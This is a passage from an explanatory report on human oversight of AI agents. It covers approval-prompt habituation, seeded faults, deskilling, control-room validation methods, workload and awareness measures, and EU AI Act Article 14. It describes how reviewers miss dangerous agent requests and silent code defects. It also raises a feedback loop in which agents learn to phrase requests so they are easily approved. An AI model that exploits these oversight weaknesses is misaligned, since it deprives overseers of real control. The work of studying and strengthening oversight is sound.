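Reducing the number of requests is the best remedy, because it also saves time. In a 2014 experiment that Vance and colleagues cite, showing a dialog more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to a third. It also matters which requests are removed. If standing rules and narrow credentials safely remove 900 harmless requests from 1,000 that include 10 dangerous ones, the reviewer sees 100, and the share that are dangerous rises from 1% to 10%. In the search for tools, the same rise in prevalence cut misses from 30% to 16%. However, every action the reviewer no longer sees needs some other protection.

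Changing a warning's appearance slows habituation but doesn't stop it. In the app-store experiment, another group saw warnings that alternated among 16 variations, half of them animated. This group's rejection rate for forbidden permissions fell from 87% to 76%, compared with 55% for the fixed design. The software takes little work to write, but on a control-room console, moving or brightly coloured requests would draw attention away from the alarms. It is also unclear how much variety helps when only one request in a hundred is dangerous.

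Vance and colleagues also cite a 2007 laboratory study in which people ignored risky warnings less often when the option buttons changed places at random. This is some evidence against keeping the buttons fixed, but the study didn't examine how often people press the wrong button by mistake. A designer can safely get some of the benefit by varying the border or layout of the evidence while keeping Yes and No in place.

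**Seeded faults.** Airports in many countries already use software that inserts images of guns or explosives into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. The software notifies the screener at once if she has spotted a planted image. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to take extra training.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find the real ones. Students searched screens of letters for rare targets. The researchers mixed in extra screens that always contained a target and showed the students where it was. In the experiment that tracked the eye movements of 32 students, detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant rise in false alarms. The extra screens seem to help by making targets appear more common, which leads people to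 look for their features.

But when the students had two kinds of target to find and only one kind was planted, they got no better at finding the other. An approval system that plants only dangerous deletions would probably not help anyone notice a confidential file being sent to an outsider. Each important kind of danger needs its own planted examples, and they have to look real. CREST's guide for security staff, *What Improves People's Ability to Detect Rare Targets*, expresses doubt that projected images can yet look real enough to make threats seem more common.

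Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of improving the search for rare targets. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also raised false alarms.

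Seeded faults also take up the reviewer's time. Three agents that together send 60 requests an hour produce 720 in a twelve-hour shift. If 1% are dangerous, the reviewer sees about 7 dangerous requests. Raising the prevalence to 10% takes 72 seeded faults. Reviewing these at 33.2 seconds each takes 40 minutes and raises the reviewer's utilisation from 55% to 61%. The system should stop adding seeded faults during an emergency, and approving one must never carry out a real action.

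Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more when people learned the result of every decision, probably because nearly every result confirmed that nothing was there. A message congratulating the reviewer after each safe approval could make her less suspicious. Giving feedback only on the seeded faults and on real errors is safer.

There is good evidence that rotation helps with continuous watching, since Mackworth's observers recovered after half an hour of rest. A reviewer who gets 60 requests an hour reaches the fiftieth after 50 minutes, and at about the fiftieth request Anthropic's testers were refusing only one dangerous command in twenty. Swapping reviewers before then is worth trying, but nobody has shown that a break restores the refusal rate, and the rarity of dangerous commands would affect the fresh reviewer too. Each handover also takes time, because the new reviewer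 has to learn what every agent is doing.

Requiring a reason for each approval has the weakest support. It is meant to make the reviewer think before approving, but Becker and colleagues list several similar attempts that failed in visual search. Forcing people to wait before they answered didn't eliminate misses, and neither did showing them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. Asking which item looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was present, did work, but the misses returned when people then had to decide whether that item was the target.

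Typing a ten-word reason takes about 15 seconds at 40 words a minute, so requiring one for each of 60 requests an hour would raise utilisation from 55% to 80%. People would soon paste in the same phrase every time. Requiring a reason only for refusals would push reviewers towards approval, because refusing would take more work. The requirement is more promising for the few irreversible requests, where reviewers could enter a fact, such as how many of the files came from the incident folder, instead of an opinion. The reviewer has to look at the files to answer that, though she may still approve the deletion afterwards.

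### Losing the skill to intervene

A reviewer who approves by reflex at the end of a shift may be more careful the next morning, but lost skill takes longer to restore. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people least able to take over when they are most needed. An operator who rarely controls a plant by hand gets worse at it, and knows less about the plant's current state because she hasn't been controlling it. Yet she has to handle the failures that the automation can't. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned by running it manually, which their successors would not have done.

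Her paper drew on industrial experience and earlier research, not an experiment, but later evidence supports part of it. In a study published in 2014 by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though many said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Approving an agent's command is much closer to these tasks than to hand-flying.

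*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. A person who approves an agent's work instead of doing it gets less practice at looking for evidence and working out problems, the skills that oversight requires. Beginners may never acquire them. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers came to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests.

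Much of the evidence in this position paper is indirect. It includes developers' accounts of losing concentration and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether anyone became worse at catching an agent's errors. Anthropic's fall from 17% to 5% doesn't measure it either, because it happened within single sessions.

A 2025 colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues comes closer. It followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients and the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods, so the AI may not have caused the whole decline. The doctors were also using an aid,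 not supervising an agent. The study makes the 2026 argument plausible, but nobody has tested reviewers before and after a year of approving agents' actions.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for its user to judge, whereas an agent's user has to authorise its actions while the task is still running. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve any request that reads smoothly, training could favour agents whose requests are easy to approve over agents whose actions are safe.

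Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI to preserve their skill. The night operator could clear the server's disk herself once a month, deciding which logs to keep and checking the copies before she deletes anything. This might take an hour, and she should do it on a quiet night with the agent switched off. She would then have a recent memory of what a normal clean-up involves when the agent next asks to delete 340 files.

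## Testing whether the operator can do the job

A designer can calculate that a job is impossible for the operator. If the calculation doesn't rule the job out, the designer still has to watch real operators at the finished console, simulate a night when a lot goes wrong, and count what they miss.

### How nuclear regulators test a control room

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has one of the most detailed procedures for testing whether operators can do the job. The NRC calls for integrated system validation in NUREG-0711, its guide for reviewing how plant designers have allowed for human abilities and limits. In this test, crews run the complete control room on a simulator, with its real displays, software and procedures. Before the test, the designers should have checked that the console has everything the task analysis called for and that each part follows the design guidelines.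 A console can pass those checks and still be too demanding for the people who use it. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997) set out an earlier version of the method for the regulator in *Integrated System Validation*.

The testers first choose the scenarios. The NRC wants these to include equipment failures, tasks that have caused trouble before, faults that no procedure fully covers, and a sudden rush of signals after a quiet spell. Some should be designed to provoke errors, so that the testers can see whether operators recover. The NRC also warns against choosing too many scenarios that are easy to run, follow the textbook, or are expected to go well.

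A suitable scenario for the night operator starts at three in the morning, after two quiet hours. A power dip stops the cooling pump and trips the overfill probe just as the agent asks to delete 340 files, including 12 from the incident folder. This is the worst credible combination of demands. The first two share a cause and the third can arrive at any time, so all three could happen at once.

Test participants should be the people who will do the job. The NRC excludes anyone from the design organisation, anyone who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews picked for their good performance. Participants train until their performance stops improving, but they don't practise the test scenarios. Those who run the test must never have worked on the design. A software company that tests an approval screen on its own engineers breaks most of these rules.

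### Setting the pass criteria first

The testers should set the pass criteria before the test begins. Otherwise, they may be tempted to call it a success when an operator takes 29 seconds to open a valve that she had to open within 30. The NRC accepts four grounds for a criterion: an engineering requirement, a comparison with one existing system, a comparison with many, or expert judgement. The criteria below are invented for the night operator.

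| Measure | Criterion | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Time to open the cooling valve** | 25 seconds or less in every run | Engineering requirement of 30 seconds, less a margin |
| **Dangerous requests approved** | None of 59 planted ones | Expert judgement that a 5% miss rate is tolerable |
| **Safe requests refused** | No more than with the present screen | Comparison with one existing system |
| **Recovery from a wrong payment** | Cancelled within the ten-minute hold | Engineering requirement |

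The margin matters because performance will probably vary more in daily work than in the test. Without the criterion for safe requests, a design could pass even if operators refused every request.

Under the NRC's guide, designers must resolve any failure on a pass-or-fail measure before the regulator accepts the design. Other measures, called diagnostic, help explain a failure but don't decide the result.

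Even a careful test can make the design look better than it is. Operators may try harder because someone is watching, or behave as they think the testers want, and a tester can unintentionally give a hint. The guide also notes that a simulation may lack the usual conflict between production and safety. Refusing an override in a simulator doesn't cause a missed delivery, so an operator may refuse more readily there than she would at work.

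The guide calls for a new validation when a modification changes the operators' tasks or workload in ways that could affect performance. This could happen often with AI agents. If a new version of the agent sends twice as many requests, or describes them more persuasively, the earlier validation no longer applies, even though the screen looks the same.

### Asking about workload

NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, is a common questionnaire for measuring workload. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own performance, effort and frustration. Each scale runs from 0 to 100, and higher numbers are worse, even for performance, where 0 means perfect.

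In the full version, people also compare the scales in pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, and the number of times a person chooses a scale becomes its weight:

*TLX* = Σ *wᵢrᵢ* / 15

Here *rᵢ* is the rating on scale *i* and *wᵢ* is that scale's weight. Many researchers skip the comparisons and use the unweighted average of the ratings, called raw TLX.

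Suppose the night operator rates mental demand 80, physical demand 10, time pressure 90, performance 40, effort 70 and frustration 40. Her raw score is 55. If she chooses time pressure five times, mental demand four, effort three, performance two, frustration once and physical demand never, her weighted score is 73. A tester therefore can't meaningfully compare a raw score from one console with a weighted score from another.

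No TLX score marks the point where work becomes unsafe, and one rating for a whole shift can hide a frantic minute among hours of calm. For approval screens, the most serious weakness is that someone who hasn't noticed a danger has no reason to find the task demanding. In Hossain and colleagues' study of four approval screens, the screen with the short description had the lowest raw TLX, but its users approved dangerous requests most often.

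### Measuring spare attention

A secondary task shows how much attention the main job leaves the operator. For example, she presses a pedal whenever she hears a tone, first with nothing else to do and then while she runs the console. If she responds in 0.4 seconds with nothing else to do, but takes 0.9 seconds and misses a third of the tones during the reactor alarm, she has little attention to spare during the alarm. Unlike a questionnaire at the end, this test shows when she ran short of attention.

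The extra task also adds to the load it is supposed to measure. Some people will keep up their score on the tones by giving the reactor less attention. Others will ignore the tones as soon as they get busy, which is the right thing to do but makes the reaction times hard to interpret. And if Wickens is right that tasks interfere more when they need the same mental resources, a test that uses a tone and a pedal could miss an overload that comes mostly from reading.

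It is often better to use something that already belongs to the job, such as answering routine calls from the loading bay. The tester can time the answers without adding anything artificial. (The NRC uses "secondary tasks" in another sense, for the work of finding and arranging screens, which it also wants testers to measure.)

### Freezing the screen

Mica Endsley, who divided situation awareness into perception, comprehension and projection, also developed a way to measure it. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, the tester stops the simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks questions about the situation. The night operator might have to answer these:

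- What is the reactor's temperature? (perception)
- Is the cooling keeping up? (comprehension)
- Will the temperature pass its limit in the next minute? (projection)
- Which files will the agent's pending request delete? (comprehension)

The tester checks each answer against the simulator's record, usually allowing a small error on numbers, and reports the share of correct answers to each question. If 18 of 20 operators know the temperature but only 9 know whether the cooling is keeping up, the designer should show the expected temperature beside the actual one rather than enlarge the digits.

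One drawback of the method is that it tests what people remember. A good operator may not memorise a reading she can find in half a second, so a wrong answer doesn't always indicate a fault in the console. The questions also teach people what to watch, and later scores may rise for that reason alone. Each freeze also interrupts the work, and even a few seconds can make people lose their place. Testers should therefore time the cooling valve in separate runs.

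When two measures of the same thing disagree, the NRC wants the testers to find out why. For example, if operators rate their awareness as high but get half of the SAGAT questions wrong, the most likely explanation is that they don't know what they have missed, which a questionnaire alone would not reveal.

### Confident reviewers who missed the error

An experiment with a coding agent shows how far people's confidence can diverge from their ability to detect problems. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some of them had accepted work without evaluating it and recognised this only afterwards. The researchers then gave six short programming tasks to each of 36 people who knew some Python. An agent wrote the code, and the participant decided when it was ready.

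The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. In the other two, it had an obvious defect that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. According to the instructions, the checks covered only basic functions, so a pass didn't guarantee correct code.

Participants readily dealt with errors that a failed check revealed, but they resolved only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. For 34 of the 43 defects they did not resolve (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

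Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things often called oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully someone thinks she has checked. Behavioural oversight is the checking an observer can see, such as running a test or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether she found and fixed the defect. Participants did plenty of visible checking, as the count for the silent defects shows.

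| How far the participant got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than the compulsory check | 65 |
| Examined a risk that mattered for this task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

Participants corrected two more defects in other ways. Most of the failures came early, when people reran the example they had been given or told the agent to "check" its own code. In one task, the program had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the given example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

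A company that logs whether reviewers open the details of a request is measuring behavioural oversight, and nine in ten of these participants did well on that measure. The pass criterion must instead be effective oversight, which the tester can measure only by knowing where the faults are.

Participants caught 75% of the defects in the refund task but 8% in a task about merging class times, although their confidence was similar in both. A tester who planted only one kind of fault could have reported almost any detection rate, depending on which kind they chose. The test therefore needs several kinds, including ones the designers expect people to miss.

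Detection also rose from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second. Between the rounds, participants saw which of their solutions were wrong, and one said afterwards that this made them suspect a trap. Practice may have helped too. The first figure is probably closer to the detection rate when operators don't expect a fault, so testers should give more weight to early results than to those from operators who have worked out what the test is for.

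The order of the tasks may matter as well. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the evidence is weak, but it is easy to avoid planting a fault right after a visible failure.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time correcting the code, so the difference doesn't show that slower review catches more defects. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably predict who would succeed.

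These were short laboratory exercises, and at least one participant said the low stakes made careful checking seem unnecessary. Detection might be better in real work because errors have consequences, or worse because faults are rarer, but neither possibility makes the confidence ratings more useful.

### Better judgement or more refusals?

Once testers have the detection and refusal rates, they can ask whether a new screen helped people recognise danger or only made them stricter. The approval study provides a worked example. With the short description, people refused 54 of 120 dangerous requests (45.0%) and 10 of 120 safe ones (8.3%). The formulas for sensitivity and criterion give

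*d′* = *z*(0.450) − *z*(0.083) = −0.126 + 1.383 ≈ 1.26

*c* = −½ [−0.126 − 1.383] ≈ 0.75

With the Ledger, the screen organised around an action's consequences, they refused 91 dangerous requests (75.8%) and 17 safe ones (14.2%):

*d′* = *z*(0.758) − *z*(0.142) = 0.701 + 1.073 ≈ 1.77

*c* = −½ [0.701 − 1.073] ≈ 0.19

Sensitivity rose by about 0.5, but the criterion also fell by almost 0.6, so reviewers became much more willing to refuse. If only the criterion had changed, sensitivity would have stayed at 1.26, and reviewers who refused 14.2% of safe requests would have refused about 57% of dangerous ones. Strictness alone could therefore have caused the rise from 45% to 57%, but the further rise to 76% required better judgement.

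The change in strictness is also more certain than the change in sensitivity. If we treat every decision as independent, the 95% interval for the rise in sensitivity runs from just below zero to about 1.1, while the interval for the fall in the criterion runs from about 0.3 to 0.8. The real intervals are probably wider, because each person made 12 decisions. Pooling 20 people who differ widely in how readily they refuse also tends to make sensitivity look a little lower than it is for a typical person.

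Daily work is likely to undo the change in the criterion, because danger is rarer there than in the study. If that rarity pushed the criterion back up to 0.75, reviewers with the Ledger would approve about 45% of dangerous requests instead of 24%, even with their sensitivity unchanged at 1.77. A tester should therefore report both sensitivity and the criterion, and should run at least part of the test with dangerous requests as rare as they will be in use.

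### How many planted faults are enough

Suppose the night operator and her colleagues catch all 30 faults in a test. This sounds like proof that they miss almost nothing, but people who miss one fault in ten would still catch all 30 about 4% of the time, since 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04. After *n* faults without a miss, the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level, is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

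For 30 faults this is 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of faults gives a quick approximation, in this case 10%. The last column of the table shows how long the review would take if one request in 100 were dangerous and each took 33.2 seconds.

| Faults, none missed | Miss rate could still be | Review time at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 28 hours |
| 59 | 5.0% | 54 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 92 hours |
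| 299 | 1.0% | 276 hours |

A single miss in 30 raises the plausible limit to about 15%.

Making one request in ten dangerous would cut the hours of testing by nine-tenths, but people find more targets when targets are common, so the result would be too favourable. A company could use a short test with frequent faults to reject bad screens, then keep planting occasional faults after launch until it has enough data.

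Requiring a perfect score would also fail many operators who are within the 5% limit. An operator who misses 2% of faults would fail the 59-fault test about 70% of the time. A test with 93 faults and one permitted miss supports the same 5% limit, and the same operator would fail it about 56% of the time. Adding more faults and permitting more misses would make the test fairer, but it would also take longer.

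The formula also assumes that each fault tests detection independently. Showing one alert operator fifty-nine nearly identical deletions mostly measures how well she spots that kind of deletion. The testers should spread the faults over several operators, several kinds of danger, and the start and end of the shift.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, some companies will have a legal reason to collect such evidence. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

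These duties don't apply yet. An amending EU regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Whether an AI agent counts as high-risk depends on what it is for, not on the fact that it is an agent.

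Article 14 lists what the people in charge must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. It doesn't specify a test or a detection rate. The evidence in the table is a suggestion based on the methods above.

| Ability required | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| **Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies** | Share of planted faults detected at the planned workload |
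| **Stay aware of automation bias** | Unsafe approvals with a misleading description from the agent, compared with none |
| **Interpret the output correctly** | Answers about what a pending action would do |
| **Disregard, override or reverse the output** | Wrong refusals, and the share of wrong approvals that operators reverse in time |
| **Stop the system in a safe state** | Timed stops in the middle of a task, then an inspection of what the system left behind |

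The requirement on automation bias covers only awareness of the bias. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* knew that passing checks didn't guarantee correct code, but many still relied on the checks. Similarly, a warning in the manual could make operators aware of the bias without making them better at resisting it. A provider who wants to show effective oversight therefore also needs the detection rates.

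It is also unclear how much testing the authorities will expect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) anticipates a range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a particular setting. An experiment is needed to show whether a tired operator with four other windows open will press a stop button in time, because a checklist can confirm only that the button exists.

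The contents list of a draft European standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the German standards body DIN, includes clauses on reaction time, on overload and conflict, and on testing for automation bias. DIN gave 7 October 2026 as the end of the public enquiry, so the text may still change. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards for the AI Act available by the last quarter of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Until the standards are approved, providers can use practical recommendations from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

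Deciding who is responsible for the test is harder. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the law divides the duty to reduce automation bias between the provider, who builds the system, and the deployer, who uses it. A provider can test the screen with representative reviewers, but the deployer decides how many agents each person supervises, how long the shifts last and what other work the person has. If the provider tested one reviewer with two agents, and the plant's night operator supervises five agents while also running a reactor, the provider's detection rate is weak evidence of hers. The plant has to repeat the test at its own console, with its own operators, during the night shift.
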